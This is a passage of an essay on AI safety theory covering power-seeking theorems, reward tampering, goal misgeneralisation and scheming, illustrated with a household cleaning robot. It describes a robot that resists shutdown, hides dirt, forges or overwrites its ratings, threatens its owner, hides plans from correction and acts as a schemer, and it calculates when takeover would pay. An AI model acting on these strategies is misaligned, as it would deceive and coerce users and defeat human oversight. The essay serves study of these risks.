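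Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions on the environment, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first set as favour the other. A switched-off agent has only one possible future, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

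POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the return from acting optimally from state s with discount factor γ. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A doorway from which the robot can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

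An agent can therefore seek power in this sense by keeping a choice of two rooms. The authors conjectured that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they did not prove it, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why such agents would disempower others.

The tendency to avoid shutdown also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that considers only the next step is equally likely to favour any state it can reach, even if one of them offers more choices later.

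### Agents that do not choose the best option

Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to staying on, and no two shutdown settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown.

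This covers the satisficer in the table, which uses the same numbers as their Pac-Man example. When being off is worth 0, the satisficer always stays on. In the other four cases, it is equally likely to switch off or stay on. It never favours shutdown, so settling for a good enough outcome does not reverse the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that choose the worst outcome, agents that try several random options and keep the best, and one kind of quantilizer.

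The table also shows that the result depends little on the agent. Averaged over the six rows, the maximiser and the satisficer each switch off a third of the time, as would an agent that ignored the rewards and chose an outcome at random. This is because the six rows treat all three outcomes alike, so any rule that considers only the rewards must choose each outcome equally often on average. The agents tend to stay on because two of the three outcomes leave them on.

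An agent can't be redirected towards outcomes it is unable to reach, so its capability matters. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to leave the first room to explore the rest of the level. DQN, a learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, so changing the reward for items found elsewhere doesn't change its behavior. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can be redirected far more easily. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

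The household robot is capable enough for this to apply. The same training method might have produced a gardener or a burglar if the rewards had been different, but that does not show that a reward for cleaning produces a burglar.

### Whether a cleaning reward is typical

In these theorems, "most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging a reward function's values among the possible states or outcomes. Each rearrangement counts equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

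The theorems still apply to a robot whose reward is capped, because rearranging numbers between 0 and 1 keeps them in that range. But the theorems depend only on which option is better. A reward function that favours staying on by a millionth of a point counts as much as one that favours it by a full point, even though the size of the advantage is crucial to whether a risky takeover is worth attempting.

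The effect of shutdown is easier to see from the robot's actual reward than from counting rearrangements. Suppose the owner who approves on 97% of days wants to switch the robot off for good after day 100 of its planned 365. The robot would lose about 257 points, so it has a reason to prevent her. The designers could remove this reason by giving the robot 0.97 points for every evening it spends switched off. They could easily add this rule, even though few random rearrangements would include it.

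Resources are similar. The robot has reason to want a spare battery if it sometimes runs out of power before finishing the stairs, but a third battery would help little if two are always enough.

The difference between a typical reward and a cleaning reward matters most for takeover. An agent that controlled the planet could bring about vastly more outcomes than one confined to a house. If takeover had no drawbacks and were certain to succeed, most ways of reassigning the cleaning reward's values among outcomes would therefore favour it, because they would assign high values to outcomes far outside the house. The original reward assigns them to a clean house, which the robot can achieve without taking over.

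This is less reassuring if the robot is rewarded for the owner's rating rather than for cleanliness itself. The rating could be 1 because the house is clean, but also because the robot controls the owner or the owner's phone. Many more world states have a high rating than have a clean house, and in some of them the robot has a great deal of power. The theorems do not model the reward channel, so they do not cover how an agent might reach those states.

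Thorstad makes a broader objection to counting rearrangements. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that does not show the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit it. We cannot conclude that a trained agent might easily have had different values without knowing how training gives agents their values, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include that process.

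This objection seems right about probability, since the theorems cannot show that a cleaning robot has, say, a 90% chance of wanting to avoid shutdown. They are still useful as a warning to designers who assume that nearly any reward will leave an agent content to be switched off.

### More ways to be switched off

Thorstad also objects that, if the number of options is what matters, designers can change it. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem's reasoning then implies that most reward functions would favour going there.

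The same trick works in the hall. If the robot could be shut down in any of a hundred poses, each with its own reward, then 100 of the 102 possible outcomes would be forms of shutdown, and shutdown would be best in about 98% of cases.

One reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't care about its pose and would treat all hundred as a single outcome. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a hundred ways of being off can count as one, then we can't tell what an agent will prefer from the number of options alone.

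The household robot's rating does not depend on the pose in which it is switched off, and it usually doesn't depend on who governs the country either. Taking over the government would give the robot a huge number of new options, nearly all worth the same to it. They would still count separately in the theorem, because rearranging the reward could give any of them a high value.

Thorstad also argues that the results about shutdown support a different step of the argument for AI takeover. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown explains why we couldn't turn it off. But avoiding shutdown does not show that it is trying to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues say an agent gains power when it becomes better able to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to save the whales or drink green tea.

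That leaves open whether an agent would disempower people so that nobody could switch it off. For the household robot, the answer again depends on the threshold.

### When little is known about an agent's goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines what we can predict about artificial agents while assuming little about what they want. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only three general tendencies: to preserve options, to preserve current goals and to leave less of the future to chance.

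This seems only superficially similar to what Turner and colleagues found. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts whether disempowering humans would preserve an agent's options at all, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Preferring to have options is also different from trying to make them as secure as possible. An agent that only prefers to have options might avoid irreversible actions without trying to protect every option it has.

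All three tendencies give the household robot some reason to avoid permanent shutdown. Leaving less to chance could also mean keeping spare parts, or making sure the owner's mood doesn't affect her rating. But a takeover attempt would leave a great deal to chance unless the robot were almost sure to win.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has asked whether artificial agents will pursue power by default. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, it is hard to say whether a robot gains more power from a cupboard of spare parts or from the trust of everyone on the street. Tarsney thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A modest reward is also least able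 to deter these agents from seeking power.

Together, these results support the weak form of instrumental convergence fairly well. They support the strong form only if we also assume, for example, that the agent always has a use for more resources and can seize them at little risk. An agent with an ambitious goal always has a use for more resources, but a robot that maximises a capped rating may not.

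### From reward functions to trained agents

The theorems also don't show that an agent wants what its reward function rewards. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this, but speculate that different rewards would still give agents different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, the theory would predict that advanced training produces power-seeking agents for most rewards.

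Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) initially defended the study of optimal policies against a critic who argued that they have little to do with how intelligent agents behave, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and need infinite computation. The critic's example was that nobody can predict much about people by working out the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproduction.

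Turner replied that simplified models are a reasonable place to start. He argued that if we can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent should see it too, even if its behaviour isn't optimal. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about the internal goals an agent uses to plan, rather than about optimal behaviour for a reward function.

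On this reading, the theorems apply to whatever goal the household robot has learned to plan for, which may not be its capped rating.

The critic also raised the possibility that training is good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. The robot might then learn to wash floors and obey its owner without considering whether either improves its future ratings. Agents trained on almost any reward could do well at their tasks without seeking power, even if a count of reward functions suggested otherwise.

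Thorstad is also optimistic about training, but for a different reason. He accepts that trained agents will probably have somewhat faulty goals, but argues that a small fault, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, is hardly dangerous. He also argues that most of the well-known examples of badly mistaken goals come from simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understood why the plan was wrong, but weak evidence about what it would do if it could carry out such plans and had been trained with rewards for results.

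## How an agent can obtain approval without doing the task

The theorems about power leave out the reward channel. For the household robot, this channel runs from the owner's eyes and judgement through her phone and the home network to a number stored in the robot's memory. Training responds only to that number, which the robot can raise by interfering anywhere along the channel as well as by cleaning.

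### From the floor to the memory cell

The easiest thing for the household robot to interfere with is what its owner sees. It might sweep dirt under the rug or clean only the rooms she walks through in the evening. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an office robot whose reward depends on its own camera. That robot might cover messes with material it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that corrupts observations it shares with its judge may lose information it needs for its own work. The household robot avoids this problem because it and its owner observe the house separately, so it can deceive her and still know where all the dirt is.

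The owner may also misjudge the robot's work even when she sees the office accurately. In the office example, more cleaning uses more bleach, so a designer might reward the robot for using bleach. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The owner makes the same mistake if she judges the cleaning by the smell of lemon cleaner. Several hours of inspection might change her mind, but she inspects for only a minute each evening, and the robot's reward depends on what she notices in that minute.

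The robot could also flatter the owner or threaten to break something, since a 1 from her is worth the same whether she is delighted or frightened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* singles out rewards that depend on a person as particularly concerning, because they give an agent reason to coerce or harm that person.

Once she has typed her number, the robot can ignore her opinion. It could send a different number from a copy of her app, or overwrite the one in memory. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update that gives it the maximum reward whatever it does. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable game-playing agent might set its score directly. Similarly, when researchers in the 1950s let rats press a button that stimulated the brain's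 pleasure centre, the rats kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

Capping the reward does little to prevent these strategies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests a cap as a defence against gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but notes that it can't prevent a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Hiding dirt or forging numbers earns an ordinary good rating, which no cap would rule out.

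These tricks add little for a robot that already averages 0.95, but the defenders' premise that good cleaning earns nearly all the reward applies only to a robot that has already learned to clean. Early in training, a clumsy robot might average 0.4 and find it easier to learn to hide dirt than to remove it. If hiding dirt earns more than cleaning badly, the robot may never learn to clean well, since it has no reason to give up an easy source of reward.

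### Whether the agent can tell the signal from what it stands for

A robot might stumble on such tricks, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for them, because it cannot tell from its experience whether people are rewarding it for the state of the world or for the arrival of the signal.

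Their example rules out a careless judge by supposing a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which measures without error how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a program passes it to the agent as its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that replacing the box with an economic statistic would probably only make matters worse, since people care about more than GDP and the figure would still have to reach the agent through some physical system. He also stressed that the agent has to learn how the world works, because nobody can write down the rules of the real world the way programmers can write down the rules of chess.

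For the household robot, the argument runs as follows:

1. On every evening so far, the robot's reward has matched both the owner's opinion and the number in its memory. It can explain its rewards by either one.
2. More evenings of the same kind won't settle the matter, because both explanations predict the same rewards.
3. The robot can settle it by making the opinion and the number differ. In the magic box example, the agent puts a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera.
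4. The agent then receives the reward written on the paper, since the camera is its only source of reward. This refutes the idea that reward follows the box.
5. From then on, the agent plans to maximise the number its camera sees, and it has reason to stop anyone from interfering with that number.

The test is lopsided because the agent's reward arrives through the signal whatever the agent tries, so no result can count against the explanation that the signal is what matters. Even if the owner discovers the forged number and punishes the robot with a 0, that 0 has no effect until it reaches the robot's memory.

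### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its surroundings work.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning something new, and acts rationally on that understanding.
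3. It has no large built-in bias against the explanation that its reward comes from the physical signal.
4. A test that separates the two explanations is possible, and costs little whichever is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

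Cohen guessed how likely each of the six assumptions is to fail among very advanced agents whose developers take no precautions against this argument, deliberately leaning towards optimism. His highest figures, which show where he thinks the argument is weakest, were a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of such agents, a 30% chance that the assumption about cheap tests fails for at least 30%, and a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35%. He gave only a 10% chance that every such agent would break at least one of the six assumptions.

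An agent's bias depends heavily on its experience. Cohen accepts that a program that has only ever seen chessboards would probably favour the simple idea that reward comes from winning at chess, because the alternative requires it to imagine a planet, a computer on that planet and a memory cell in the computer. The household robot already knows about phones and computers, so the alternative requires hardly any extra imagination. Cohen adds that an agent that dismissed such a reasonable idea without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable ideas too, which would make it less competent.

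The assumption that tests sacrifice little reward looks weakest when the reward is modest. A memory that always showed 1 would earn the robot with the satisfied owner only about 11 extra points over its year of service. If a test loses it at most one evening's reward, the test is worth running when the robot thinks there is at least a 9% chance that only the stored number matters. With a week left, the robot could gain at most 0.21 points, so the test isn't worth running at all.

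The expected loss is higher if the owner would scrap a robot she caught tampering. With a 5% chance of being caught at the start of the year, the robot with the satisfied owner would lose about 18 points on average, which is more than the 11 it could gain. The robot whose owner approves on only 40% of days would lose about 7 points on average and could gain up to 219. A well-rated robot therefore has the same reason to avoid experiments as it has to avoid takeover.

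Cohen has a good reply, which is that the agent can choose whichever available test would lose it the least. Designers would have to block every low-loss experiment that an extremely advanced agent could think of. The robot may not even need to experiment. If the owner mistypes 0.9 as 0.1, the robot can learn from the accident at no risk. Cohen agrees that a short horizon casts serious doubt on this assumption, but expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

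Some researchers reject an earlier step in the argument, that training on reward produces an agent that tries to get reward. If they are right, the robot might understand that it could forge its ratings but have no interest in doing so.

### Why a reward of at most 1 might use up all the energy

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that a robot that has fixed its stored number at 1 would still try to make it more likely that the camera will go on seeing a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans could damage the camera. More energy can always reduce the risk a little further, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that this would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

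This argument still applies when the reward is capped. Like the agent that keeps recounting its ten paperclips, the robot never has a reason to stop adding protection if protection has no downside and each addition reduces the risk a little more. A finite horizon alone doesn't change that, though it rules out defences that take too long to build.

Adding a small penalty for protection changes the result much more. Suppose an unprotected robot has a 10% chance of losing everything, and it loses 0.01 points for each unit of protection it adds. The table shows how many units it adds if each unit halves the remaining risk, and how many it adds if protection works less well and n units only divide the original risk by n + 1.

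| Points at stake | Each unit halves the risk | n units divide the risk by n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 365 (one year) | 11 | 59 |
| 10,000 (endless, with a daily discount factor of 0.9999) | 16 | 315 |
| Unlimited (endless, without discounting) | No limit | No limit |

Cohen and Hutter's last step therefore fails when only a finite amount of reward is at stake and protecting it has a real downside for the agent. The step works only for agents that care about reward forever or for which effort has no downside. Their conclusion about energy is correct for those agents but too strong for many others.

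But designers may find it hard to impose a lasting penalty for effort. If they subtract it from the robot's reward, it reaches the memory cell by the same route as the rating, so a robot that controls the cell can write a 1 and leave out the deduction. Everitt and colleagues observe, in a similar case, that a reward function can't punish an agent once it has been replaced. The penalty would discourage the steps the robot takes before it controls the cell, but it wouldn't limit the fortress the robot builds afterwards. The robot can't erase the physical consequences of its actions in this way, such as the risk that people fight back.

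Capturing the signal also gives the robot something to hide. Suppose it has secured a year of perfect ratings, but there is a 20% chance that the owner will find out and it will lose them all. Staying quiet then has an expected value of 292 points. If a successful takeover would secure all 365 points and a failed one would leave the robot with nothing, takeover is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 80%, compared with 97% for the honest robot with a satisfied owner.

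### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues ask whether designers can build an agent that has no reason to tamper with its reward process, however capable it becomes. They doubt that isolating or encrypting that process would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A diagram can therefore prove that the agent has no such reason, but not that it has one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

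In the household robot's diagram, the path the owner wants runs from the robot's action to the state of the floor and then to the reward. A second path runs through the reward function, the program that turns information into reward, and a third runs through the information that program receives. Everitt and colleagues treat the second and third paths as separate problems because they need different remedies.

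In one example of the reward function problem, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both rewards to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

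The remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, Θ_t the reward function at that time, and k the time at which the agent plans. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, so it can gain by changing Θ_t. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every future state with the current function, so it gains nothing directly by replacing the function later. A household robot of this kind would predict that a rewritten reward program would give it a 1 in a filthy house, but it would score that house with its present program.

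This agent might still resist correction, because it has reason to keep its program as it is if it foresees that a corrected one would change its later behaviour. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a version that plans as though it will always follow its present reward function. That agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

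One condition of the result is that the reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also mention that even an ordinary agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. A robot with an average rating of 0.95 comes close to this case, but anything that threatens its future ratings takes it further away.

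Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't protect the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. The present reward function would count the fake diamonds as real, so the agent has reason to add them. The household robot's reward function is a simple program that reads the number sent by the owner's phone. Her eyes, her opinion and her phone all affect that number before the program reads it, so the remedy leaves most of an approval reward unprotected.

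Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies for an agent tampering with the inputs to its reward function. The first is to base the reward on the agent's entire history and reward only a sequence of actions known to complete the task, but designers who knew that sequence could program it directly. The second, more promising remedy is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the world. A robot that has swept dirt under the rug knows the dirt is there, so it would receive a low reward even if the owner were delighted. This works only if the reward function can interpret the robot's beliefs correctly and the robot's observations sometimes reveal whether the floor is clean.

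Cohen calls this remedy unworkable in general, because he thinks it requires designers to give the agent a perfect model of the world. Everitt and colleagues require less, since they let the agent learn its model. But somebody would still have to find the robot's belief about the floor inside that learned model and be sure that it represented the floor itself and not, say, the owner's impression of it. Their paper proves that a suitable reward function exists for the grid, but it doesn't provide a method of finding one for a house.

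In another of their designs, the agent treats the owner's ratings as evidence about what she wants. It gains nothing by forging a rating, because a forged rating carries no information about her wishes. But it still has reason to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate her to get it. It could also ignore a correct rating if its designers had given it a wrong assumption about how her ratings relate to her wishes.

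### Correcting the reward with feedback

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose that a reward may not have to be right at first if people can keep correcting it. An agent would learn mostly from measurable signals in the world. A neural network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps if a user wanted help getting fit, or from exam results if they wanted help learning Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would change how it combined the signals. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

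Silver defended the idea on a podcast with the example of a system that makes too many paperclips. He said that once people showed distress, the system would adapt its reward and stop before it covered the world in paperclips. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the approach needed an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes (2025) replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the agent could raise each of these signals in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. His most developed example is an agent that has five years to help somebody learn Spanish. It could copy itself and have the copies earn or steal as much money as possible, in case the money proved useful, for example to pay for tutors, better successor AIs or research into brain-computer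 interfaces. The agent could also bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

The Spanish tutor is a good test case for modest rewards, because its task is narrow, its deadline is fixed and an exam normally has a top mark. Byrnes shows that the agent would still have a reason to gather resources, but not that the reason is strong. If ordinary lessons would earn an expected 85 marks out of 100 and getting caught stealing would mean a 0, stealing would need more than an 85% chance of success to be the better plan. Bribing one examiner might meet that threshold more easily than robbing banks around the world. Five years also gives the agent plenty of time to find a safe opportunity.

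User feedback adds another signal, but Byrnes argues that the agent could raise its score by forcing the user to give positive feedback. Adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. He compares the possible reward functions to a hundred-dimensional snake pit, in which it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses where to stand.

Silver's paperclip example works if people notice the problem while they can still do something about it. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail when agents become good enough at planning to plan around correction, much as a person packs a lunch when the cafeteria may be closed. Such an agent would hide what it was doing until nobody could correct it.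 Cohen thinks that asking the owner to approve each action in advance would add little protection, because a plan to gain power already has to look innocent to succeed.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. This would answer part of Byrnes's objection, since the agent would have no reason to block the user's corrections, but it would still have a reason to put the step counter on the paint shaker. Byrnes also considers giving the agent a shorter deadline, such as an hour to improve the user's fitness. He agrees that this might remove the motive for disempowering people, but only by giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope to get from such agents.

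### Honest ratings that reward the wrong thing

Feedback can mislead an agent even if nobody has tampered with the feedback. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream and eats vegetables only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so the assistant may mistake a means to her goal for the goal itself.

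Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a waiting state worth 0. Occasionally it can enter an intermediate state worth −1, which gives it access to a goal state worth a large amount, M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the waiting state. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle. But if the reward function gives the agent a little credit for the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, the agent may stay there forever and earn −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. They prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends is enough to cause this if M is large enough and chances to leave the waiting state are rare enough.

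The same thing can happen with ratings capped at 1. Suppose the household robot can do a deep clean whenever the house needs one, which happens after 98 ordinary days on average. It piles the furniture in the hall on one day and finishes the next. To the owner, the finished house is worth 1, an ordinary day 0 and the day of clutter −0.005. But suppose she is pleased to see the work under way and rates the day of clutter 0.05. Repeating the cycle then earns the robot 1.05 points every hundred days, while leaving the furniture in the hall earns it 0.05 a day, or 5 points over the same period.

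The owner saw the hall correctly, reported her approval sincerely and kept full control of her phone, but she mistakenly rated the clutter by what she expected it to lead to. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake automatically. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards in the short pieces of behaviour they are shown. If people also consider what each piece will lead to, the method can treat those expectations as rewards. In the three-state example, if chances to leave the waiting state are rare, this produces the worst result once the goal's reward is slightly larger than the intermediate state's penalty.

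Their theorems about the worst result cover only this small example, and they acknowledge that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely reach the real goal but can easily stay at a step on the way to it. In the household example, the result is a cluttered hall, but many useful steps involve gathering resources. An owner who wants only a clean house but gives high ratings for stocking up on detergent, or for earning money towards repairs, is rewarding the robot for accumulating things.

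## What an agent trained on a modest reward comes to want

A robot that gets high ratings for stocking up on detergent may come to want either detergent or high ratings. All the thresholds worked out so far rest on the assumption that it wants ratings, which is also the first premise of the case for modest rewards. Whether that assumption holds depends on what training does to the robot.

### What a rating changes

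The household robot chooses its actions with a neural network, a large calculation governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters. In the simplest form of policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that most of this debate is about, each action leads to the following adjustment:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the situation, a for the action the robot took, and π(a | s) for the probability its network gave that action. The term starting with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. α is a small step size, and G is the return that followed the action. Designers usually subtract an average return from G, so that a below-average return makes an action less likely.

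The rating appears only inside G, as a multiplier. It affects how far the parameters move, and the robot need not perceive it or know that it exists. If the robot gets a good rating after wiping the counter, training strengthens whatever calculations led it to do so. Those calculations might have been about crumbs, the owner or ratings, and the rating would have been the same in each case.

A cap on the rating also affects only the multiplier. Ratings out of 1,000 with a step size a thousand times smaller would produce the same robot as ratings out of 1. A chess robot trained with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has its reward capped at 1 per game, but that doesn't mean the robot will be content with one win.

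### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn a goal very different from the one it was rewarded for. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward for collecting a coin, and the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites this as a famous case of a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason.

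The agent still jumped over obstacles competently, but it used this skill to pursue a goal the designers hadn't intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, because the agent earned it only for getting the coin. It was also about as modest as a reward can be, since each level had one coin and nothing more to earn afterwards.

Michael Cohen, who argues that advanced agents will tamper with their reward, doubts that very capable agents would make this mistake for long. In the Hear This Idea interview, he said that an agent unsure whether its goal is the object or the right-hand side should try the more likely one and correct itself based on the result. But the agent can correct itself this way only if it still receives reward, and Cohen acknowledged that in some of these experiments it may not. A household robot would also stop receiving reward if its maker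 ended its training before selling it.

### What the robot might want

Several motives would have led the household robot to clean well during training. The table lists the main ones and shows, for each, whether the cap of 1 a day limits what the robot would do.

| What the robot wants | Why this earned good ratings | Does the cap limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| This house clean tonight | A clean house usually pleased the owner | No, but the goal is modest anyway |
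| As many clean rooms as possible | The robot had only one house to clean | No |
| The owner's approval | Her approval determined the rating | No, though takeover would probably displease her |
| Reward in this episode | It is what training measured | Yes |
| Continued influence | Developers retrain or replace badly rated robots | No |
| An unrelated ambitious goal | Good behaviour kept the robot in service | No |
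| Nothing beyond a set of habits | The habits suited the house | There is no goal to limit |

Training in a single house can't distinguish the first two motives. The robot that wants as many clean rooms as possible resembles the chess robot. Suppose it has ten rooms to clean now, could have ten million after a takeover, and would have none if the attempt failed. However generous its ratings are, an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in a million, compared with 97% for the robot that wants ratings and has a satisfied owner.

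A robot that wants its owner's approval is safer than it may look in the table. Cohen said in the same interview that a person might not be satisfied if an agent took over the world to keep them satisfied. The owner's dissatisfaction protects people only if the robot cares what she really thinks. If it has learned to care about smiles or kind words instead, it could get them by threatening her.

The defenders assume that the agent wants reward in the current episode, and in that case the cap on reward also limits what the agent wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one working session. A robot that treats each evening as a separate episode would have to complete a takeover before that evening's rating. If it treats its whole period of service as one episode, it has far more time. *Fitness-Seekers*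 also describes an agent that cares only about the return on each single action, and considers it less likely to take over because one action is almost never enough.

Even for this motive, the cap may be weaker than it appears. The owner's app may reject any number above 1, while the memory cell can hold much larger numbers. If a robot wanted the largest possible stored number, its goal would no longer be capped at 1 once it could write to the cell. Designers could build the limit into the program that reads the cell, but a robot that can rewrite the cell might also be able to rewrite that program.

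What Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker wants to keep shaping what AI systems do after training, and it will give up reward to do so. It would prefer a rating of 0.6 that led the manufacturer to copy it into a million homes over a perfect rating followed by retirement. The cap on ratings doesn't restrain it, because it values ratings only as a way to stay in use.

The unrelated ambitious goal makes the robot a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own ends later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls schemers the scariest kind of trained model, though he thinks that agents seeking reward within an episode will plausibly try to seize control too. Redwood Research gives one reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer has to reason that good behaviour serves its goal only for now, and this extra step may fade if training never uses it. This is plausible,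 but nobody can yet say how likely it is.

Redwood Research suspects that agents driven by rote habits are less dangerous, because they are less ambitious and may stop acting coherently in unfamiliar situations.

### Turner's objection to reward as a goal

Alexander Turner's theorems about power concerned ideal agents. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the idea that trained agents want reward. He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the calculations the robot uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does.

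Turner asks why the robot would then seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, but nothing in the robot's past has made it care about being trained that way. A robot that wants rubbish in bins even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could replace that desire with a desire for button presses. Turner thinks people usually avoid directly stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason, since they would stop caring about their dogs or other things they value now.

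Turner argues that training may select agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced humans who aim to pass on their genes, and most humans don't make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the training room, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours reaching the bin.

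Turner accepts that an agent can come to seek reward. A person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about the reward, because the experience strengthens that thought. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires of this kind alongside their main ones. He also excludes AIXI, the mathematical ideal described earlier, because it maximises reward by definition.

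### Replies to Turner

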